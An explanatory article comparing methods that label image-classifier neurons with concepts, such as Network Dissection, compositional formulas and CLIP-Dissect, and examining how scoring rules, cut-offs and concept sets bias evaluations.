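# Comparing Methods That Explain Classifier Neurons with Concepts

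## How a neuron gets a concept label, and what a fair comparison must hold fixed

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a class, such as "sea lion" or "coffee mug". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer below and passes on a new number. Training on labelled photographs sets the strengths of the connections between units. Programmers don't choose what each inner unit does, so a trained network can classify photographs well even though nobody knows which properties of a photograph a given unit responds to.

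Since 2017 researchers have built programs that try to describe in words what each unit in a network responds to, such as dogs or stripes. A wrong label can do harm. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a network that reads chest X-rays and bases a finding of pneumonia on a unit labelled "lung opacity", when the unit actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. A doctor who trusts the label will trust the finding for a bad reason. So it matters which program labels more units correctly, but the field has no agreed test. A review of 19 earlier studies in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that researchers graded labels in very different ways, often without justifying their choice.

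### One classifier and its neurons

These methods are often tested on ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and a *neuron* is usually one channel, the grid of numbers that one filter produces across all positions. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, average this grid into a single number per image, which they use as the neuron's *activation*. Averaging discards where in the picture the filter responded, which they name as the main limitation of their method.

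The final layer of ResNet-50 has 1,000 neurons, one for each class. Training ties each of these *output neurons* to its class, so the class name is a known correct label. The layer just below has 2,048 neurons, but there is no list of correct labels for them.

A labelling method needs images on which to record activations (the *probing dataset*) and a list of candidate labels (the *concept set*). Oikarinen and Weng mostly used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, sometimes together with Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked and named regions. Their concept set was the 20,000 most common English words. A *concept* is a property, described in words, that an image has or lacks. Yan and colleagues formally define a concept as a function that takes an image and returns the probability that the image has the property. Human annotators give each image a 0 or a 1. CLIP,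 a model trained on pairs of images and captions to score how well a text fits an image, can supply graded values for any word without human labelling.

### Labelling as a search

With these pieces in place, labelling becomes a search through a list. Write f for the neuron, C for the concept set, D for the probing dataset and s for a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns the activations and the concept's presence across the images into one number. The label ĉ is then

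ĉ = argmax s(f, c; D), with c ranging over C.

"Argmax" means the concept c with the highest score. The program records the neuron's activation on every image in D, looks up or estimates how strongly each concept is present in each image, computes one score per concept and returns the highest-scoring one. Yan and colleagues point out that most published methods fit this formula and differ in their choice of s, C and D.

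With this formula, the search always returns a word from the list, even if none of them fits the neuron, and it cannot return a word that is missing from the list. How often missing words matter depends on the list, but *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Its method starts with the ImageNet class names and then has a language model propose more words. On average, one of the proposed words scored highest for a quarter of the neurons.

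### Recall, precision and IoU

Several scoring rules begin by turning activations into a yes or no. An activation counts as high if it lies above a cut-off, for instance among the neuron's top 5% across the probing dataset. Concept probabilities become a yes from 0.5 upwards. Every image then falls into one of four cells:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Activation high** | both | neuron only |
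| **Activation not high** | concept only | neither |

Three rules come from the counts in these cells:

- Recall = both / (both + neuron only). This is the share of high-activation images that contain the concept.
- Precision = both / (both + concept only). This is the share of images with the concept on which the activation is high.
- IoU, or intersection over union = both / (both + neuron only + concept only).

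Papers differ in what they call "recall" and "precision". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron's behaviour, which gives the definitions above. It is equally valid to treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms. The same three researchers do this in their later paper, where the formula for "recall" is the one given here for "precision". IoU is the same under either reading.

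Oikarinen and colleagues show how the rules differ using a made-up neuron, a set of four concepts and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on pets, so its activation is high on the first three images and low on the rest.

| Concept | Both | Neuron only | Concept only | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
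| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. All three high-activation images show animals, and recall takes no account of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are animals too and leave the neuron quiet. Precision gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" the same perfect score, because every dog and every cat activates the neuron and precision ignores what else does. Only IoU puts "pet" alone at the top, since it charges a concept for both kinds of mismatch. (The example is also the starting point for the tests of 18 metrics in the same paper.)

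Without "pet" on the list, the neuron's label would be "animal" under recall and "dog" under IoU, while "dog" and "cat" would tie under precision. With "pet" on the list but the last three images removed, "pet" and "animal" would be indistinguishable under every rule, because every remaining animal would be a pet.

People still use recall despite its weakness because it is cheaper to measure. A human rater has to look only at the images with high activation, while precision and IoU require someone to decide which images in the whole probing dataset contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as a main reason why studies with paid raters have measured recall or something close to it.

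IoU identifies the right concept only if the cut-off suits the neuron. Consider a hypothetical ResNet-50 neuron that activates most strongly on one breed of dog and next most strongly on other dogs. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 per class, and Oikarinen and Weng count 118 classes of dog breeds, so about 5,900 of the photographs show dogs. A cut-off at the top 5% marks 2,500 images as high, all of them dogs. The breed then gets an IoU of 50/2,500, or 0.02, while "dog" gets 2,500/5,900, or 0.42, so IoU selects "dog". If the cut-off is the top 0.1%, only 50 images count as high, and the breed scores 1 while "dog" scores below 0.01. Oikarinen and colleagues tune the cut-off for each rule on a small sample of neurons that they exclude from the results, and they concede that one cut-off is unlikely to work well for all neurons.

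### Choosing a label and grading it

A scoring rule can choose a label, as in the search above, or grade a label that a method has already chosen, but using the same rule for both causes problems.

Suppose methods A and B choose labels from the same concept set using the same images. A picks the label with the highest score s, and B uses another rule. If both labels are then graded by s on those images, A wins or ties on every neuron, whatever the activations are. In the pets example without "pet", a method that chooses by recall returns "animal" and a method that chooses by precision may return "dog". "Animal" wins by 1 to 0.67 when the two labels are graded by recall, but "dog" wins by 1 to 0.5 when they are graded by precision.

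If a method picks labels for their high recall, grading by recall on new images no longer guarantees that it wins but still favors it, because a label with high recall on one set of photographs will tend to have high recall on another. New images are still necessary because a search through 20,000 words will turn up some that fit the labelling images only by luck. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ask that labelling and grading use separate images.

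It is harder to say how much the tilt matters in practice. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that generates images from each label and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. It uses two metrics. *Activation AUC* is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. *Mean activation difference*, or MAD, is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on the others, which the benchmark also divides by the spread of the neuron's activations on the ordinary photographs. On ResNet-50, INVERT, which chooses its labels by AUC, led CLIP-Dissect on AUC (0.96 to 0.95) but trailed it on MAD (4.62 to 4.98). The same reversal appeared on both networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. Kopf and colleagues warn that their AUC results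 may favour INVERT because of how it chooses labels. The reversal fits the expected tilt but doesn't prove it, since the AUC gap is tiny compared with the variation between neurons, and INVERT led on both metrics on one further network, a vision transformer.

A method can share both a scoring rule and an image generator with the benchmark that evaluates it. LINE, the method with the language model, generates images of each proposed word and keeps the word whose images activate the neuron most on average. For any one neuron, MAD as the CoSy benchmark computes it equals that average minus a constant, divided by another constant, so the two rank concepts in the same order. LINE also uses the same image generator as the benchmark, so Zaigrajew and colleagues tested it with a different one. Its benchmark scores fell but stayed above those of its rivals. This test separates the effect of the shared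 generator from the rest of LINE's lead, but LINE and the benchmark still share a scoring rule.

Their second check is more informative. It uses no generated pictures, and grades a label by the correlation between the neuron's activations and a vision-language model's estimates of how well the label fits each image. LINE came first on four of six networks. Describe-and-Dissect, a rival method, came first on the two Places365 scene networks, although LINE had beaten it there on both AUC and MAD. A bug in Describe-and-Dissect's code had affected that method's results on two of the four networks where LINE led. LINE's lead therefore holds on more than one measure, but the winner on the scene networks depends on the measure used.

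A milder form of the problem arises when a method's settings are chosen on the same network used to test it. One of the rules that Oikarinen and Weng tried, weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI), favours words that fit a neuron's top images better than they fit the top images of other neurons. They chose the settings that worked best on the output neurons of ResNet-50, such as using the top 28 images, and then reported WPMI's accuracy on output neurons of the same network. They also reused the score of their preferred variant as a grade, calling a neuron "interpretable" if its winning label scored above a threshold. This reuse had independent support from human evaluators who judged labels against images. On their scale from 0 to 1, labels above the threshold averaged 0.75, compared with 0.53 for those below.

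### Two families of methods

The methods so far all start from a single neuron and look for words to describe it. A second family starts from the images or the whole layer. These methods cluster image patches, or neurons, that behave alike inside the network, and treat each cluster as a concept. They then rank the clusters for a class by an importance score, which measures how much each cluster contributes to the classifier's output. For the class "zebra", a cluster of striped patches might rank first. The clusters come without names, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that most concepts extracted in this unsupervised way still need an explanation method or a person to say what they are.

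The families explain different things about a neuron. Its label describes which images activate it, while an importance score describes how that activity affects the output. A neuron could detect stripes perfectly and contribute nothing to "zebra", and no IoU score would show this. In real networks, labels and effects on the output are only loosely related. Oikarinen and Weng found a correlation of 0.12 between the strength of a connection and the similarity in meaning of the labels at its two ends, across all two million connections into ResNet-50's final layer. A high rank in one family is therefore no evidence of a high rank in the other.

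### What differs between published comparisons

Even within the first family, published comparisons differ in almost every input to the formula. The table shows the output-neuron tests from CLIP-Dissect and the two later comparisons.

| | Oikarinen and Weng | Kopf and colleagues | Zaigrajew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 | six networks | six networks, partly different ones |
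| Layer | final | second to last | late hidden layers |
| Images for choosing labels | several sets, among them ImageNet validation and Broden | 50,000 training images | for LINE, ImageNet validation, then generated pictures |
| Concept set | from 1,000 class names to 20,000 words | differs by method | for LINE, class names plus a language model's proposals |
| Source of concept labels for grading | the known class name | generated pictures | generated pictures; a vision-language model |
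| Grading rule | exact match or similarity of wording | AUC, MAD | AUC, MAD, correlation |

A difference in any one of these rows can change a result. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the 20,000 common words with the 1,000 class names and changed nothing else, the similarity between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the correct names rose from 0.53 to 0.97, because the list now contained the exact correct names. In the CoSy benchmark, CLIP-Dissect could choose from 20,000 words plus the class names, while INVERT had only the class names, so the results partly reflect the difference in vocabulary.

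Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, even when their tables use the same row labels. Kopf and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.96 for INVERT on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran the same benchmark on the same layer of the same architecture, also trained on ImageNet, and got 0.87 and 0.88. The first team sampled 50 neurons at random and the second averaged over 100, and there may have been other differences. The scores differ by about 0.08 between the papers, several times the 0.01 difference between the methods.

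A comparison of methods should give every method the same neurons, images and concept set. It should then score all the labels on separate images, using a rule that none of the methods used to choose labels. A comparison of scoring rules should vary only the rule. The concept set is the hardest to keep the same, because some methods don't have one. MILAN, for example, is a captioning model that writes free descriptions of a neuron's top images. In the CoSy benchmark, it produced phrases such as "white areas" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues think its low scores are due in large part to the difficulty of generating pictures of such things. If so, the scores depended on the picture generator as well as the label.

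## Network Dissection: overlap with labelled image regions

An activation map records where in a picture a filter responded. To use that position for labelling, a program needs pictures in which someone has marked where each concept is. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled such pictures and labelled each neuron by comparing the region where it is most active with the region that shows each concept.

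The pictures come from the Broden collection, which merges five older datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scenes have an average of 38 pictures each, while colours have an average of 59,250.

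### From activation map to label

For each neuron, Network Dissection goes through these steps:

1. Run all the Broden pictures through the network and keep the neuron's whole activation map for each one.
2. Find the cut-off that only 0.5% of the values in all these maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in the new pixels by interpolating between the old ones.
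4. Mark every pixel that reaches the cut-off as active.
5. Compute the IoU between the active pixels and each concept's pixels, over all the pictures together.
6. Label the neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, count the neuron as a *detector* of the concept.

IoU is the same ratio as before, except that it now counts pixels instead of images. With M(x) for the active pixels in picture x and L(x) for the pixels labelled with concept c,

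IoU(c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|, summed over the pictures x.

The program adds up the pixels across all pictures before it divides, so a dog that fills the frame counts for more than one in the distance. It also leaves out pictures that have no labels in the concept's category, because a picture whose objects nobody labelled may still contain a dog.

Bau and colleagues paid raters to check the labels of inner neurons. The neurons came from AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, which the researchers had trained to classify scenes. For each neuron, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and voted on whether the label described most of the highlighted regions. Among the neurons that people had been able to describe, raters accepted 37% of the labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of the descriptions written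 by people for those layers.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the paper, breaks these votes down by category. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 86% of the labels for scene neurons but 39% for texture neurons, although each group had only about 20 neurons. The votes are closest to a measure of recall, so raters could have accepted a label that was too broad. Oikarinen and Weng later ran a stricter test on output neurons.

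### One neuron, two cut-offs

The label can depend on the 0.5% chosen in step 2, as it did for the dog-breed neuron in the previous section. In a constructed example, a single picture shows a dog that covers 2,000 pixels, 400 of them on its head. The neuron responds most strongly around the face and more weakly across the body.

| Cut-off | Active pixels | Active on the head | Active on the dog | IoU with "head" | IoU with "dog" |
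|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 350 | 500 | 350/550 = 0.64 | 500/2,000 = 0.25 |
| Loose | 2,200 | 400 | 1,800 | 400/2,200 = 0.18 | 1,800/2,400 = 0.75 |

The same neuron gets the label "head" at the strict cut-off and "dog" at the loose one because IoU depends heavily on size. When one region lies inside another, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger, so a concept scores highest when it covers about as many pixels as the active region.

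The other two rules from the previous section, recall and precision, each give the same concept the higher score at both cut-offs. Recall is higher for "dog" (1.00 against 0.70, then 0.82 against 0.18). It can never be higher for "head", because every pixel of the head is also a pixel of the dog. Precision is higher for "head" (0.88 against 0.25, then 1.00 against 0.90).

Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing in real neurons when they varied the cut-off from 0.25% to 4%. One neuron responded to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose cut-off the best label for both was "brown". Across the whole layer, looser cut-offs produced more labels for colours and textures, while a cut-off stricter than 0.5% found fewer objects. They chose 0.5% because they wanted to know what is specific to each neuron. That is a sensible reason for a strict cut-off, but "brown" isn't a mistake, since both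 neurons also respond to brown things, though less strongly.

### Counting detectors

To compare whole networks, Bau and colleagues counted the concepts for which a layer has at least one detector. They called this count the number of *unique detectors*. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to classify scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet.

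The most common kind of concept changes with depth. Among the AlexNet neurons that people could describe, Zhou and colleagues report that 36 of 57 in the first layer were colour neurons and 2 were object neurons. In the fifth layer, 12 of 194 were colour neurons and 114 were object neurons.

Most of the unique detectors counted in AlexNet's fifth layer can't be an accident of searching through 1,197 concepts. Bau and colleagues replaced the layer's 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that later layers could undo exactly, so the mixtures held the same information for classifying pictures. When they ran the same search on the mixtures with the same thresholds, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%.

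*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) still uses the count, but applies it to learned mixtures rather than random ones. In a ResNet-18, 407 of the learned mixtures passed the 0.04 threshold, and together they covered 269 concepts.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 threshold "surprisingly low" and notes that even the best neurons shown in the original paper reach an IoU of only 0.30. Two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.04 when they share less than 8% of their pixels, which is a weak basis for calling a neuron a "dog detector". The threshold is still well above chance. If the active 0.5% of pixels were scattered at random, the expected IoU with any concept would be about 0.005 at most.

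Bau and colleagues report that the networks keep the same ranking when the IoU threshold changes, although the counts change. This supports the ranking but not the absolute counts.

The two thresholds also interact. The active region is always 0.5% of all pixels, so if a concept fills a larger share p, the IoU can't exceed 0.005/p. This limit drops below 0.04 when p is above 12.5%. If sky filled 15% of the pixels, for example, a neuron that responded only to sky would not count as a sky detector. A concept that fills less than 0.02% of the pixels can't reach 0.04 either, even if the neuron covers all of it. (Leaving out pictures without labels of the right category shifts these limits somewhat.) If the active region is instead 4% of all pixels, the lower limit rises to 0.16% and the upper limit to 100%, so very common concepts such as colours can reach 0.04. This fits the shift towards colours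 that Zhou and colleagues observed.

The count also depends on the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues warn that a neuron for something without a name in Broden, such as the corner of a room, will not count. Neither will a neuron for something much narrower than a Broden concept, such as one that responds only to the legs of wooden stools, because its IoU with "chair" will be low. This could affect the comparison between training sets, since many ImageNet classes are dog breeds and a neuron for one breed would have a low IoU with "dog". Bau and colleagues explain the lead of scene-trained networks differently. They say that a scene contains many objects, so a network that classifies scenes benefits from detecting objects. Both explanations may be true, and the count can't distinguish between them. Even with the same vocabulary, the count depends on which pictures are in the collection.

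A layer with more neurons has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues list this as a possible bias of their measure. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of neurons in the layer, VGG came first instead of ResNet. They kept the plain count because they wanted to know how many different concepts a network covers. The share of neurons that are detectors would be a more natural measure of how likely a given neuron is to have a usable label.

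### Formulas instead of single concepts

Even the best available single-word label may describe a neuron poorly. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore lets the label be a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This formula selects pixels that show water or a river and are not blue. The program then computes IoU as before.

Mu and Andreas's 1,105 concepts, combined with the connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, give about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, which makes it difficult to score them all. Mu and Andreas therefore use *beam search*, which follows only the most promising candidates. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with every other concept and every connective, scores the results, and again keeps the best ten. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum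 length.

They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts, as in Network Dissection, and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron had the label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula included "pitch", "volleyball court", "baseball field" and "tennis court", excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. The neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general, and "bullring" happened to be the closest single concept in Broden.

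Mu and Andreas then read the ten-concept formulas of 128 random neurons. They judged 69% to be meaningful combinations and 31% to be *polysemantic*, meaning that the neuron responds to at least some unrelated things. In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words looked unrelated but the images had something in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A formula can thus partly make up for a missing label, but a person has to look at the images to recognise what they share.

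### A label for each range of activation

Formulas don't remove the dependence on the cut-off, since Mu and Andreas also used the top 0.5%. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) addressed this in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* by giving each neuron several labels. They used K-means clustering to divide the neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range.

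In the dog example, the strict cut-off gives the top range, with the label "head". The next range would contain the 1,700 pixels that are active only at the loose cut-off. Of these, 1,300 lie on the dog, including 50 on its head. For this range, "dog" has an IoU of 1,300/2,400, or 0.54, and "dog AND NOT head" has a higher IoU of 1,250/2,050, or 0.61. Using one label for each range describes the neuron better than either label alone, and removes the need to decide which cut-off is right.

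Real neurons often behave this way. La Rosa and colleagues found that lower activation ranges tend to cover the surroundings of whatever the highest range detects. One neuron responded to streets in every range, in increasingly specific settings as activation rose. Another was labelled "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges. They judged that about 85% of 128 neurons responded to unrelated things across all five ranges, though they describe this judgement as subjective.

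The average IoU over the five ranges was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for ordinary three-concept formulas and 0.05 for single concepts. This looks like a large improvement, but the average is misleading:

| Range | Mean IoU | Share of neurons with only a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, which have learned nothing, and got default labels such as "black OR blue OR grey" in every range. The lowest range therefore has the best IoU but the least informative labels. Region size again explains the high IoU, since two unrelated regions that each fill 40% of the pixels have an expected IoU of 0.25, while two that each fill 0.5% have an expected IoU of 0.0025. In the highest range, which is the one comparable to earlier work, the IoU was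 0.09 against 0.08. The gain from clustering is the extra labels for ranges 3 and 4, which earlier methods ignored.

All of this still needs labelled pixels. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replace the human annotators with a segmentation model that can outline any concept a user types in. On a scene network, the mean IoU in the highest range was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. In the lowest range, the human outlines scored slightly higher, 0.219 against 0.212. Each IoU is measured against a different set of outlines, so a higher figure doesn't show that the labels are more accurate. The results do suggest that the method can work on unannotated pictures, which would let every method in a comparison use the same concept set.

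### Do longer formulas explain more?

The rise in IoU with length doesn't settle this, because a search with a higher limit on length still includes the shorter formulas, so the best available IoU can't fall. Longer labels are also more distinctive, but that doesn't help much either. Mu and Andreas found that 42% of the single-concept labels were unique to one neuron, compared with 97% of the three-concept formulas, and took this as a sign of specialised neurons. But with 12 billion formulas to choose from, even two very similar neurons would rarely get the same one.

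Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, evaluated the formulas with a measure that the search had not used. Their *detection accuracy* is the share of pictures containing the concept in which the neuron's active region overlaps it, so it counts pictures instead of pixels. They compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on four networks. By IoU, the formula scored higher for at least 99.8% of neurons in each network. By detection accuracy, the single concept scored higher for 54% to 56% of neurons in three networks and for 38% in AlexNet. They conclude that IoU favours longer formulas simply because they are longer.

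However, detection accuracy is also biased, in this case against labels that use OR. If concepts A and B never occur in the same picture, the detection accuracy of "A OR B" is a weighted average of their separate accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. Most of the formulas that La Rosa and colleagues examined used OR. Suppose the sports-ground neuron responds to every bullring and to most tennis courts. Adding "tennis court" to its label lowers the detection accuracy, although the label now describes more of what the neuron does.

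A better indication comes from several measures side by side. La Rosa and colleagues report these averages for a ResNet-18:

| Measure | Single concept | Three-concept formula |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Recall: share of active pixels that the label covers | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Precision: share of the label's pixels that are active | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Similarity of activations when only the labelled region is visible | 0.62 | 0.57 |

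Recall is the table's most direct measure of how much of the neuron's behaviour the label explains, and it hardly differs between single concepts and formulas. On average, about 85% of the active pixels lie outside the label with either method. IoU can rise more than recall and precision because it is never higher than the lower of the two, so a label that scores well on only one gets a low IoU. Recall and precision varied less between neurons with formulas than with single concepts, which suggests that formulas mainly balance the two better. The last row shows whether the neuron still responds in the same way when everything in the picture except the labelled region is hidden. Longer formulas did no better there, though the differences between neurons were much larger than the gap between the averages.

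One could blame the search, since beam search may miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, rule this out for formulas of three concepts with an algorithm that always finds the highest IoU. Beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The gain in those cases was tiny: from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. (The second change happens to carry the average across the 0.04 threshold.)

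Their comparison also produced formulas with the same IoU but different meanings. One of them, "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", seems to describe a neuron that responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms, but no picture in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The algorithm instead returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which fits the same pixels and implies nothing untested about ball pits.

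The best evidence in favour of longer formulas comes from changing the pictures. One neuron with a formula for water that is not blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network changed its answer to "grotto", as did several other networks. One could not have predicted this from the label "water" alone, so here the added "NOT blue" was informative about the network. They picked such examples by hand, so this one doesn't show how often the extra terms in a formula are informative.

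## CLIP-Dissect: output neurons whose class name is known

Network Dissection can only label a neuron with concepts that someone has marked in its image dataset. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2022, needs no marked images because it uses CLIP to estimate how well any word fits any image. Users can change the images without changing the list of words. On Oikarinen and Weng's hardware, CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

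The same paper proposed testing labelling methods by applying them to a network's output neurons and comparing the resulting labels with the class names. Later papers have reused this test. Most people who use these methods want labels for hidden neurons, so the value of the test depends on whether a method that does well on output neurons also does well on hidden ones.

### From images and words to a label

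CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Training has moved the embeddings of images and their captions close together. CLIP-Dissect uses the encoders in three steps:

1. Compute an embedding I_i for every image and T_m for every word, and multiply them to get a matrix P with entries P_im = I_i · T_m. Column m shows how well word m fits each image.
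2. Run the images through the network under study and record neuron k's average activation on each one. These numbers form the vector q_k.
3. Compare q_k with every column of P using a scoring rule, and return the word with the highest score.

With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 20,000 words, P has a billion entries, but it doesn't depend on the network, so the same matrix can be used for every neuron.

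CLIP-Dissect can choose a word as a neuron's label even if no image shows the thing it names. Oikarinen and Weng tested this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small images that includes no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of the 118 output neurons for dog breeds and the right species for 22 of the 59 for birds. It identified two heron neurons from images of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection can't do this, since the IoU of a missing concept is always zero. The drawback is that a label may name something the neuron never received as input during the search.

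### Four scoring rules

Oikarinen and Weng tried four rules for the third step. The simplest is *cosine similarity*, which measures the angle between the neuron's activations and the word's column P_m:

cos(m, k) = (P_m · q_k) / (|P_m| |q_k|)

They suspect that it performs poorly because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. A made-up sea lion neuron and five images show how this can happen:

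| | Sea lion | Kitchen | Beach | Desk | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CLIP score for "sea lion" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| CLIP score for "photo" | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"Photo" beats "sea lion" by 0.95 to 0.90. The neuron responds equally to the last four images, and the almost constant scores for "photo" match this better than the scores for "sea lion", which are higher for images of places by the sea.

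*Rank reorder* uses only the order in which CLIP ranks the images. It takes the neuron's activations and reassigns them, giving the largest to the image with the highest CLIP score, the second largest to the next image, and so on. If q′_k is the reordered vector, the score is

−‖q′_k − q_k‖_p = −(Σ |q′_ki − q_ki|^p)^(1/p), summed over the images i.

The best possible score is 0, when CLIP and the neuron rank the images in the same order. Using ranks avoids directly comparing CLIP scores and activations, which have different scales. In the example, "sea lion" scores 0. For "photo", the kitchen gets the 4 and the sea lion gets a 2, so the score is −2.5 with p = 3. Oikarinen and Weng also used p = 3, and applied the rule only to each neuron's top 5% of images.

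*WPMI*, the rule from the first section that favours words specific to a neuron's top images, considers only a fixed number of these images, the set B_k:

WPMI(m, k) = log p(m | B_k) − λ log p(m)

To get these probabilities, the program first converts the CLIP scores of each image x_i into probabilities that add up to 1 over all words:

p(m | x_i) = exp(a P_im) / Σ_j exp(a P_ij)

The probability p(m | B_k) is the product of p(m | x_i) over the images in B_k, and p(m) is the average of p(m | B_j) over all neurons j in the layer. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the denominator is the same for every word, so the first term ranks words by their average CLIP score on the top images. The second term lowers the score of words such as "photo" that fit the top images of many neurons. Oikarinen and Weng set a = 2 and λ = 0.6 and used 28 images per neuron.

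WPMI requires someone to decide how many images belong in B_k, although the right number may vary between neurons. *SoftWPMI*, their own extension, instead gives each image a probability w_i of belonging to the set. This falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. The first term becomes

Σ log(1 − w_i + w_i p(m | x_i)), summed over the images i,

and the second term changes in the same way. For this rule they set a = 10 and λ = 1.

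A single unsuitable image does less damage under SoftWPMI. Suppose a neuron's 1st and 50th images show sea lions, and its 100th shows a surfer. "Sea lion" has a probability of 0.5 on the first two images and 0.0001 on the third, while "water" has 0.05 on all three. If WPMI used these three images, its products would be 0.000025 for "sea lion" and 0.000125 for "water", so "water" would lead. Under SoftWPMI, the factor for the surfer can't fall below 0.03. The products are then about 0.0077 and 0.0003, and "sea lion" leads. (Both calculations leave out the second term.)

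### Comparing labels with class names

When the concept set includes the class names, Oikarinen and Weng report *top-1 accuracy*, the share of output neurons whose highest-scoring label is exactly the class name. Otherwise they give partial credit, since "seal" is a better label for the "sea lion" neuron than "teapot". They embed the label and the class name and take the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 when the texts are identical. *CLIP cos* uses CLIP's text encoder, and *mpnet cos* uses a separate model for comparing the meaning of sentences.

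Oikarinen and Weng argue that this test is objective and needs no human raters. They also argue that a class name describes the neuron's real function, while raters usually see only a few top images. Their examples from hidden layers support the second point, since labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of images well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label.

They compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection and MILAN, the captioning model from the first section. MILAN learned from descriptions that crowd workers wrote for 20,000 neurons. For a new neuron, it writes a description based on the 15 images with the highest activation, and it too uses WPMI to choose among possible descriptions. The results for the ImageNet ResNet-50 were as follows:

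| Method | Images | Concept set | CLIP cos | mpnet cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | none | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.746 | 0.416 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.766 | 0.470 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
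| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 words | 0.741 | 0.395 |
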